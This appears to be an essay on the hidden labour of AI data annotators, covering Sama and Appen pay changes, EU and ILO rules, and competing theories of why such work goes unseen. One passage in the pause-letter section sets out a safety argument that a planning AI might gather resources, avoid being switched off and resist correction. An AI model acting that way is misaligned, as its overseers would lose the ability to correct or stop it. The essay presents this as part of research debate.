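Sama made further changes during the second assessment. It began counting compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and delays beyond a worker's control as paid time. It also raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 685 shillings, about $5, to 30,805. Sama called this a living wage, but its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

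The rise looks better over a longer period. Sama's junior labellers on the OpenAI contract had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings in 2021. The 2025 floor was 47 percent higher, while Kenyan prices had gone up by roughly a quarter. The rise can't all be credited to publicity, because the government also raised minimum wages in those years and Sama may have had to compete for staff. Still, Sama promised a living wage after both the bad press and Fairwork's first visit. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a raise that followed exposure, but it came too late for the OpenAI labellers, and Sama closed in 2026.

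Appen's site in Cavite made 15 changes and scored four points. It stopped using software that could monitor workers' screens, and removed a clause that let it collect data on trade union membership. Content moderators got ten extra days of paid leave a year, and counselling that continues for two weeks after they leave the job. The union federation UNI Global recommends at least 24 months, and data workers' joint demands, published by Superrr, also include support after leaving. None of the 15 changes raised the basic wage of about $278 a month.

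Fairwork seems to have got more from companies by privately showing them a bad score than newspapers did by surprising them. But the method works best on companies that agree to take part.

### Whether the new laws reach Nairobi or Caracas

The EU's Platform Work Directive contains much of what the Kenyan association wants. If the facts show that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A person, not a program, must decide to close her account. The platform must also give workers a private way to contact each other, which addresses the problem that Kanyugi's contact list solved.

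Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Workers may have to wait if their government is late, because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until it is in national law. The directive also covers only platform work performed in the EU. An Outlier annotator in Portugal can benefit even though Outlier's owner, Scale, is American, but one in Nairobi or Caracas can't, wherever her platform is based. Fairwork has noted that the new state rules cover online work only in part.

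Because data work crosses borders, it is a natural subject for the International Labour Organization, which took up platform work at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. In 2025 delegates decided that the new standard would be a convention with a non-binding recommendation. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so an annotator in Kenya or Venezuela can use it if her country ratifies it, passes the necessary laws and enforces them against a company in San Francisco. Enforcement may be difficult. Meta, for example, spent years arguing that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Annotators are also unlikely to get much help from the United States, which has ratified only 14 of the organisation's roughly 190 conventions.

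Supply-chain law instead puts pressure on clients, which suits an industry where they set so many of the terms. A 2024 EU directive requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those abroad. The EU has since narrowed the directive, which will now apply from July 2029 to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. The revision also removed the EU-wide rule on suing for damages, leaving that to each country's law.

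Amazon, Google and Meta sell more than enough in Europe to be covered by the rules. From 2029, an annotator in Nairobi or Caracas should be able to complain to one of them, or to a European regulator, without first proving that she is an employee. A union or campaign group could also complain, which would help people who are afraid to give their names. But the annotator would have to know which company her work was for, and many annotation platforms identify projects only by a code name.

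## Why the work goes unseen: competing explanations

Explanations of why data work goes unseen differ mostly over how much of the hiding is deliberate and whether it has anything to do with AI. Some of it is deliberate, as when an annotation platform gives a project a code name so that workers won't learn who the client is. But most people who use chatbots have never thought about annotators, even though nobody set out to hide the work from them.

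### Tables, linen and chatbots

One explanation comes from the first volume of Marx's *Capital* (1867), which argues that markets make relations between people look like relations between things. A weaver and a carpenter who never meet deal with each other only through the prices of linen and tables. The price then seems to belong to the table, as its weight does, although it depends on how a whole society divides up its work. Marx compared this to religion, in which people treat beings of their own invention as independent powers, and called it the fetishism of commodities. A medieval serf, by contrast, knew how much of his labour went to his lord.

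People can know that carpenters exist and still be under this illusion. Marx thought it would survive its own discovery, just as the air stayed the same after chemists worked out which gases it contains, and would end only when people planned production together. So he gives no reason to expect much from telling ChatGPT's users about the workers in Nairobi. Kirk, in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, borrows Marx's word for a simpler complaint, that the usual picture of AI as immaterial and free of human labour is false. News reports can correct a false belief, but on Marx's account the illusion would remain.

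Marx's prediction holds up fairly well, since people went on using ChatGPT after TIME reported on the Nairobi labellers. But his theory applies equally to tables, so it can't explain why data work would be harder to see than carpentry. It also makes the confidentiality agreements puzzling, because annotation platforms wouldn't need them if markets alone hid the workers.

Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, set out the theory's account of wages. Suppose a labeller works eight hours and produces value equal to her day's pay in the first five. Her employer keeps the value of the other three hours, which is exploitation in the Marxist sense. She can't tell when she stopped working for herself, because the wage seems to cover all eight hours. If software makes her work faster for the same pay, she reaches that point sooner.

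Annotation platforms hide less than this. An Outlier worker who trains for a project without pay knows which hours those were, much as a serf knew which days he worked for his lord, but she doesn't know what the client pays Scale.

### Dividing the work before automating it

In *The Automation of General Intelligence*, the closing chapter of a history of AI, Pasquinelli (2023) connects Marx to machine learning and argues that work has to become mechanical before a machine can take it over. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) gives the example of Gaspard de Prony, a French mathematician who divided the calculation of logarithm tables into small steps for people to do by hand. Charles Babbage then designed the Difference Engine to do the steps by machine. Babbage also noticed that an employer who divides up a job can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs, and pay less for the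 easy parts.

Pasquinelli argues that AI draws on the work of a whole society. A large model learns patterns from what millions of people have written and done, and can then imitate many kinds of work at once. He thinks the fear that AI will take every job is misguided, because platforms automate managers' work first and create more insecure jobs.

Some of the cases fit his argument closely. OpenAI turned the judging of answers into a standard ranking task, and a few years later DeepSeek used a model for the same kind of comparison. On Outlier, software times the workers and monitors their screens, supervision that a foreman would once have done. But Sama kept many human team leaders, and nobody had divided the search for a faster spanning tree algorithm into steps before a model found one.

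His forecast is hard to test because almost any employment figures would fit it. He says AI first replaces workers, then moves them to other jobs and may increase their number. He also makes a more definite claim, that companies tend to automate where workers are expensive and resist. This fits data work badly, since most raters were low-paid and scattered, yet developers automated much of their work.

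A reviewer in *Critical Inquiry* found that Pasquinelli's book does not fully resolve the tension between its history of material conditions and its theory of knowledge. Another reviewer objected that workers' voices were missing, and Pasquinelli (2024) replied in *Beyond the schism* that the book doesn't use ethnographic methods. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain who wrote the confidentiality clauses or why.

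### The last mile

Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, start from the limits of software, which needs a person quickly when it can't handle a case. They imagine an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, so the software suspends him. In Hyderabad, a woman they call Ayesha compares the two pictures while a timer runs down. She clicks "okay", and he picks up a passenger who will never know she was involved. Gray and Suri estimated that about one in every 100 American Uber pickups, or 13,000 a day, depended on checks like this.

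Engineers then try to automate her task too. The improved software makes new services possible, and these fail in new places. Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile, in which attempts to eliminate human work always create more of it. The new jobs are temporary, so a group of workers may be gone before outsiders notice them.

The programming interface hides workers more literally, and without anyone having to lie. A developer writes a line of code that sends a question and gets back an answer, and the line looks much the same whether a processor or a person replies. Suri had run experiments on these platforms for years but knew little about the people who took part. When Gray asked those hiring workers what they knew about them, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

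Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that platforms often disguise labour as casual activity or consumption. According to a reader's guide to *Ghost Work* (2019), some workers try one or two tasks and move on, while the dedicated ones do 80 percent of the tasks. A company that calls its workers hobbyists may therefore be describing many of them accurately, but not those who do most of the work.

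Gray and Suri's prediction has held up better than their reasons for it. Data work did move, from tagging pictures to writing tests for office tasks, and spending on it rose while the models improved. But "always" is a strong claim, and they supported it with examples of tasks that software couldn't do reliably, such as telling hate speech from sarcasm, which newer models do much better. They also wrote that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing its predecessor, which had been trained on games between human experts. DeepMind actually trained it only against itself, without any human games.

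Go is a special case, because its rules settle who has won, whereas no rule picks out the best wedding venue. The professionals who write marking criteria for Mercor are now trying to supply similar rules for ordinary work. If they succeed often enough, machines will need people for less of it. When new tasks do appear, they won't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Paying a lawyer $400 an hour to write tests, for example, doesn't help a labeller in Nairobi who has lost work.

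### Ethics without owners

By early 2020 there were 167 sets of guidelines for ethical AI. Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, collects criticisms of them. Thilo Hagendorff, one of the critics he cites, found that the guidelines concentrate on accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers have or can imagine a technical fix. Another review found little about solidarity in them. An engineer can make a hiring program fairer without asking who owns it or what the annotators earned.

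Many critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they talk about ethics to improve their image and carry on as before. Steinhoff agrees but thinks this explanation is incomplete. Much of the research on AI ethics comes from universities and small organisations, some of them hostile to the big companies, and studies of greenwashing suggest that the public isn't easily fooled. He argues that technology companies indirectly steer this outside research towards results they can use, which they get without employing the researchers.

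If he is right, company documents should be precise about problems that have technical answers and vague about money. OpenAI's paper on its content filter fits this pattern, since it describes careful auditing but does not mention pay. So does the neglect of labour that Posada noticed in the ethical principles of around 2018.

Steinhoff also makes a stronger claim, which goes too far. He argues that the conflict between profit and ethics is insoluble because a company that spends money on anything but making a profit will lose to one that doesn't, and he points out that Marx and the free-market economist Milton Friedman would agree. But Appen gave its moderators ten extra days of leave after Fairwork's assessment and stayed in business. Competition also doesn't stop companies from meeting a standard that the law imposes on all of them.

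Critical research on AI has a similar gap. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) used software to analyse the vocabulary of 300 critical articles about AI. Words about class appeared mainly in one subfield, while words about race and gender were more widespread. The search terms used to collect the articles included racism, feminism and capitalism but not class or labour, so the sample may have missed some studies of annotators.

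Design doesn't have to leave out conflicts between workers and employers. Qin and Cheon recall the Scandinavian projects of the 1970s and 1980s in which researchers worked with trade unions on the design of workplace computer systems.

### The comparison with shirts

The simplest explanation is that buyers of most products, including AI, don't see the people who made them. Someone who buys a shirt doesn't know who sewed it. Firms subcontract to save money and avoid obligations, and they keep their suppliers' names from rivals.

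Gray and Suri's own history supports this view. They trace ghost work to the women and children who assembled matchboxes on farms for pennies in the 19th century, and to the call centres that moved to poorer countries in the late 1990s. They also say that companies have used temporary staff to avoid employment law for half a century. Tubaro (2026), in *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era*, names pressure on labour costs as a key reason platforms and outsourcing firms go to poorer countries.

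If this explanation is right, the same secrecy and low pay should appear where nobody claims that a product is autonomous, and they do. Sama's moderators were doing similar work for Facebook years before ChatGPT existed. A Memphis council member learned about xAI's data centre from the news because the company had used ordinary confidentiality agreements. This explanation accounts for most of what happened with pay and contracts.

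The comparison with ordinary goods fails with Nate, though. A shirt company doesn't tell investors that nobody sews its shirts, but Nate's investors were paying for a service without workers, so the company had to hide the workers it used. Tubaro calls such concealment, sometimes known as "fauxtomation", widespread. The comparison also fails for data. Some AI companies argue that they owe nothing for the data because their models only learn from it, while clothing companies make no such argument about cotton.

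The shirt may even be the more honest product. American law requires a label that gives the country where it was made.

### The pause letter and its critics

Some critics think data workers also get less attention because future AI is a more exciting subject. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, and more than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. It also called for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. It did not mention annotators or the people whose writing had trained the models.

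The first work the letter cited was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, beginning with "worker exploitation and massive data theft". They also objected to language that inflates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

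They agreed with some of it, including the demand for watermarks on synthetic media and the statement that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions. But they didn't want academics to make those decisions either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists and workers who had developed post-traumatic stress from filtering, and wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data.

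Gebru and colleagues were right about what the letter left out. Their dismissal of powerful AI as "imagined" looks weaker now that models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Safety researchers such as Joe Carlsmith, whom the letter cites, also argue that an AI system able to plan could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. If its goal is slightly wrong, it may resist correction. This argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious or malicious.

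Taking seriously the idea that AI systems act for themselves does not absolve their builders of responsibility, just as a dog's owner still has to pay when the dog bites someone.

Others defended the letter's subject directly. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It defends the ordinary principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, concedes that worries sometimes compete but argues that readers should assume a claim that one worry distracts from another is false until someone shows otherwise.

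In practice, the two concerns share some remedies. A confidentiality agreement that stops an annotator from complaining about her pay also stops her from reporting that a model did something alarming. In October 2023, seven months after the first letter, the Future of Life Institute itself signed a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats".

### Whether frightening headlines distract people

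Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

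The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk on the average ratings. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

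| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
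| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment, with 4,800 people. Every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or misinformation.

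Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. Participants could rate every danger as serious, while parliamentary committees and editors have limited time or space and must choose between them. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and rated AI after reading five headlines rather than years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some people to rank outcomes or support a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

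Their present harms included bias, misinformation and lost jobs, but not the pay of annotators. Someone could worry about all of those and never think about annotators in Nairobi. The AI committees in American states more or less did this when they focused on lost jobs. Other present harms may be drawing attention away from data workers.

Talk of extinction may not be much of a rival for public attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on campaigns and policy, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it had failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, to jobs, relationships and mental health, partly because extinction gives people nothing to connect with their own lives. A stranger's wages are also hard to connect with one's own life.

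Expressing concern is also easier than paying more. The political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Michael Hiscox and the economist Sandra Sequeira tested this with coffee in an American supermarket chain. When they put a Fair Trade label on the two most popular bulk coffees, sales rose by almost 10 percent. When the shops then charged 9 percent more for the cheaper of the two, its sales fell by about 30 percent.
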